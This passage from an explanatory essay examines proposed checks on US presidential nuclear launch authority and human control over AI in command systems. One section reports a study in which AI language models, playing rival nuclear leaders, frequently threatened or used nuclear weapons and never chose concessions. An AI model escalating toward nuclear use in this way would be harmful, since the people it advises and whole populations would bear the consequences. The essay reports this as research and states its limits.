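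The main reform proposals don't change the crews' role, with good reason. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, stresses how little crews know about an order. If they had a stronger veto but no more information, they would be guessing when to use it.

Warning officers know more, and they already stop false alarms. Their habit of waiting for a second sensor could become a firm rule, so that no alarm reached the president until both satellites and radars had detected an attack. With such a rule, the war room's duty officer would not have had to depart from procedure in October 1979. But holding back the first report would use up some of the few minutes available, and the rule would not help against a president who wanted to strike first.

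The job is also getting harder. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear policy official, told Knight-Boyle that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" about a warning. Sensors cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on the same type of missile. Some newer weapons glide and change course after leaving their rockets, so officers may not be able to predict where they will land. The old command system was hard to hack because it was not connected to the internet, and its replacement will be more exposed to hacking.

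### Senior commanders

The head of Strategic Command and the officers in the Pentagon's war room are the last people in the chain who would know both the order and the circumstances. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle he couldn't imagine them answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss", though he granted it was theoretically possible.

Weaver worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war than about one who goes mad in peacetime. The law permits much more in wartime. He gave the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans, which could count as proportionate if planners could show it would work. Officers may refuse only unlawful orders, so they would have the weakest grounds for refusing when a president is most likely to consider nuclear weapons.

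Congress could give commanders a veto on wider grounds. It is hard to find a past case where this would have helped. In the nuclear alert of 1969, for instance, several commanders suggested making the alert bigger. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, also object on principle. They accept that an officer's refusal might look desirable in the moment, but think it would badly damage civilian control. They also think a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on officers disobeying orders without clear legal backing.

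### A second signature

Richard Betts, whose study of Cold War advisers Horowitz and Stam reanalysed, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, suggested a different check before a nuclear first strike. The defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. The rule would not apply when the country was under enemy attack.

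They argue that this would protect presidents as well as limit them. Without it, officers who doubted an order might refuse a strike that the president had good reason to make. Two extra certifications would also make it harder for a hacker, or a rogue aide carrying the president's codes, to insert a false order. If the certifications were missing, the officers would have legal grounds to refuse.

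Under this rule, James Schlesinger would not have needed his private instruction to the military in the summer of 1974, because any order from Nixon to strike first would have come to him by law. But he would only have had to certify that the order came from Nixon, while William Saxbe, the attorney general, would have judged whether it was legal. Neither could have stopped a lawful order on the ground that the president was drunk. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025 would instead have the defense secretary judge both the order's origin and its legality, and certify the answers to Congress.

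Former commanders and several scholars dislike such changes. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, warned senators that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis in the operating forces at a critical moment". He thought he and other senior leaders had a duty to settle legal doubts before an order went out, so that crews could have complete confidence in it. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that any extra step in the launch process risks a delay that an enemy could exploit. She would rather have defence and legal officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

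Knight-Boyle adds practical objections. Presidents appoint both officials and may choose loyal ones. An unelected official would hold what amounts to a veto over an elected president. Somebody would have to decide whether the country was under attack. If the second official were dead, unreachable, or disagreed, the country might be unable to respond.

That last objection is strong against a two-person rule for every launch, but it has much less force against Betts and Waxman, who exempt retaliation. Kehler's worry about confusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the present rules already leave plenty of it. He could not tell the same committee what would happen if he refused an order. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more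 than seventy years, but that record is compatible with a fair amount of risk.

Other countries manage with more than one decision-maker. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, many nuclear states give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear. If Podvig is right about the Soviet chain of command, the Soviet Union was a superpower that for years probably needed three people to decide on a launch.

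The proposal guards against a reckless president, but its exemption for enemy attack leaves one serious gap. A president misled by a false alarm would believe the country was under attack, so the second signature would not be required. Petrov's satellites had put the Soviet leadership in the same situation.

### Congress

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to hold the check on first use. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war, which it last did in 1942, and expressly authorized such a strike.

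If this law had been in force in 1950, Truman would have needed Congress's consent to use the bomb to cover a retreat in Korea, because he was fighting there without a declaration of war. Nixon would have needed it for the nuclear strikes on North Vietnam that Kissinger's staff sketched in 1969. But the law would also have weakened Kennedy's position over West Berlin, because Khrushchev would have known that Kennedy needed Congress to agree before he could use nuclear weapons to defend the city. American allies without their own nuclear weapons still rely on a similar promise of nuclear protection.

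The bill's definition of first use is broader than its title suggests. It covers any nuclear attack that the president orders before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Taken literally, a launch on warning would count as a first use, because no warhead would have landed yet. The definition would also give two officials, one of them a general or admiral, a say over retaliation. If both died in the attack, a president who struck back might be breaking the law. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a court might read the words differently.

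Whitlark objects that 535 members of Congress cannot deliberate quickly or keep a secret, and doubts that such a divided Congress would authorize a nuclear strike even with unlimited time. Bruce Blair thought the bill was a good step but saw a different weakness. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, he imagined a president making an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons years into a war. The bill partly addresses this, because a declaration of war would have to mention nuclear strikes to authorize them, but a Congress angry after an attack might well include them.

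### More time

Feaver told the senators that the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time to think. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms control advocate, would do this by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending launch on warning. They argue in their book *The Button* (2020) that deterrence does not require an immediate response. They also want to end the president's sole authority over first use.

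More time would not have changed much in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because officers resolved them within minutes. It would have mattered if one of the alarms had reached the president, as nearly happened in Gates's story about Brzezinski. If the United States had already decided never to fire before a warhead landed, Brzezinski would have had nothing urgent to ask Carter.

Weaver gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking the missiles off alert. Engineers designed the Minuteman's guidance system to run all the time. When crews switch it off for maintenance, it often fails to start again, so nobody knows how many missiles would restart. And if both the United States and Russia stood their missiles down, each would race to re-arm in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

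These are good arguments against switching missiles off, but not against the other half of the proposal, because a president could give up launch on warning and leave every guidance system running. Weaver himself thinks launch on warning matters only in a surprise attack. In a crisis the United States would put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, so it could still retaliate if it lost the missiles in its silos. Knight-Boyle replies that an adversary might mistake those preparations for the start of an attack.

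Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set hour. She doubts that the military would adopt it, because it might weaken deterrence and allies' confidence. In 2022, however, the Biden administration confirmed that American forces could absorb a first strike and that presidents need not rely on launching under attack.

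Feaver himself suggested missile defences, as well as better communications so that a president could always reach advisers. Better communications have no obvious drawback, but Russia and China have both cited American missile defences as the reason for building new weapons, and an adversary can overwhelm interceptors by building more missiles.

Presidents could also prepare better for the minutes they would have to decide on a launch. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president has dealt with sole authority, found that most were horrified by what they learned about the nuclear plans. Whitlark wants leaders to practise, but expects them to resist because a leaked mistake would embarrass them.

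### The proposals in 2026

None of these checks has become law. Reif's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (2017) reports that the 2017 hearing was the first by a congressional committee on launch authority since 1976, and that all three witnesses urged caution about changing the system. Perry and Collina took their case to a Senate subcommittee in June 2021. Its chairman, Angus King, was at least dissatisfied with the legal checks on the president, according to Exchange Monitor's *Senators Mostly Unmoved by Disarmament Arguments* (2021).

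The Markey bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 22 January 2025, and CongressDocket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. Lieu's House version has stayed in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The war with Iran has made the question more pressing. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (May 2026) called on legislators and officials to act as the check because they thought Trump had many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. By 1 November, more than 200 organizations had urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026).

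Congress had already tried to end the war itself. In June the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order American troops out. The war went on because the resolution did not have the force of law (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). Markey's bill would have that force if it passed, but a president could veto it, and margins like those in June fall far short of the two-thirds needed to override.

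Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in September that the department was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President", according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). The added options do not change who decides, but they may shorten the time between a decision and a strike, since forces can carry out a prepared strike much sooner than an improvised one.

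### The officer in the bunker

Feaver told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of leaders had thought doing so "foolhardy in the extreme". The Soviet Union came closest to removing them with Perimeter, the back-up system whose rockets could broadcast a launch order to the silos.

Perimeter addressed the "always" half of the problem, since Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. Yarynich, a specialist on the Soviet command system, argued after the Cold War that Perimeter also gave leaders less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

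According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the planners decided against a fully automatic version and left the last step to duty officers in a protected bunker. Their experience with false alarms may explain this choice, since officers had twice caught training data that looked like an attack. An automatic system would have had nobody to catch such an error, and no one could have recalled the missiles after launch.

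But the officer in that bunker would have been a weak check. He would have had permission to launch, signs of explosions overhead, no contact with Moscow and no one else to call. He could have refused, and Soviet planners evidently thought that possibility worth keeping, but he would have had little information that could make him doubt he should launch.

Governments have since promised to keep people in the decision. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep human control over that decision, a commitment that Dumbacher worked on while in government. Congress stated in the 2025 defence act that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's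 nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to maintain human control and oversight of command systems that include AI.

Such promises are hard to check, and governments may have some temptation to break them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when a machine would carry it out, because no human could lose their nerve. The promises also mostly concern the decision to launch. Dumbacher thinks the main danger from AI comes earlier, when false information reaches the people who decide, and expects AI to be used first in early warning, intelligence and planning. A president could therefore keep the promise and still order a launch because a program misinterpreted sensor data.

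### AI models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what AI language models would do if they made the decisions. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

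Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of times each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 (both through the accident rule) |

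Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever picked one. Khrushchev's withdrawal of his missiles from Cuba would have counted as a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines made a large difference to one model, GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a time limit and in all eight with a time limit. If that result holds up, an AI adviser that looked restrained in tests without a deadline might be much less restrained when advising a president with six minutes left to decide.

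These figures have several limitations. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. The games were few, and no lives were at stake. Each game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. Payne did not run the same games with human players, so the results cannot show that people would have done better. He does cite an earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, and the American officials in Pauly's war games also held back more. Newer models have replaced all three models he tested, and they may behave differently.

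The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what any current system would do in a real crisis, but it is a reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious by default.

### What another Petrov could add

People who want a human in the loop usually point to Petrov's doubts about his satellites. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues build on the earlier Chatham House study of near-misses to make a similar case for human judgment.

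An example with invented numbers shows what such a person contributes. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but reports a false one on one night in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who knows that the world is at peace should doubt the screen, however reliable the computer rates the detection. If the same alarm comes in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that night is one in a hundred, it is about 91 per cent likely to be real. An officer's general knowledge is therefore very useful in calm times but may mislead in a crisis. On a tense but ordinary night, Petrov put the odds that his alarm was real at 50-50, which was probably much too high.

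The counterargument is that a human check adds little if the human believes the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer reports even when other evidence contradicts it. Petrov thought his colleagues would have shown it. If an officer would confirm 95 out of 100 false alarms, removing that officer would make the system only slightly more dangerous. A president with six minutes and advisers pressing for an answer may be in no better position to spot a false alarm. Unal and colleagues themselves warn that people in a crisis take mental shortcuts and act on impulse.

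Defenders and sceptics of the human check can both be right, because they have different people in mind. Defenders imagine someone who knows the equipment, has another source to consult and can say no without being ruined. Sceptics imagine someone with only a screen and a checklist. An organization can influence which kind it gets. It can staff warning centres with people who understand the software, as Petrov did, and give them independent sensors. It can also stop punishing them for being right, which the Soviet army failed to do. The drawback is on the "always" side, since an officer who is good at doubting false alarms will sometimes doubt a real one.

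It is harder to do the same for leaders. For *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023), Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues consulted former officials who had tried to train senior decision-makers to handle stress and make better decisions. Some of those decision-makers thought they needed no more training. The former officials expected to have more success with people lower in the chain of command.
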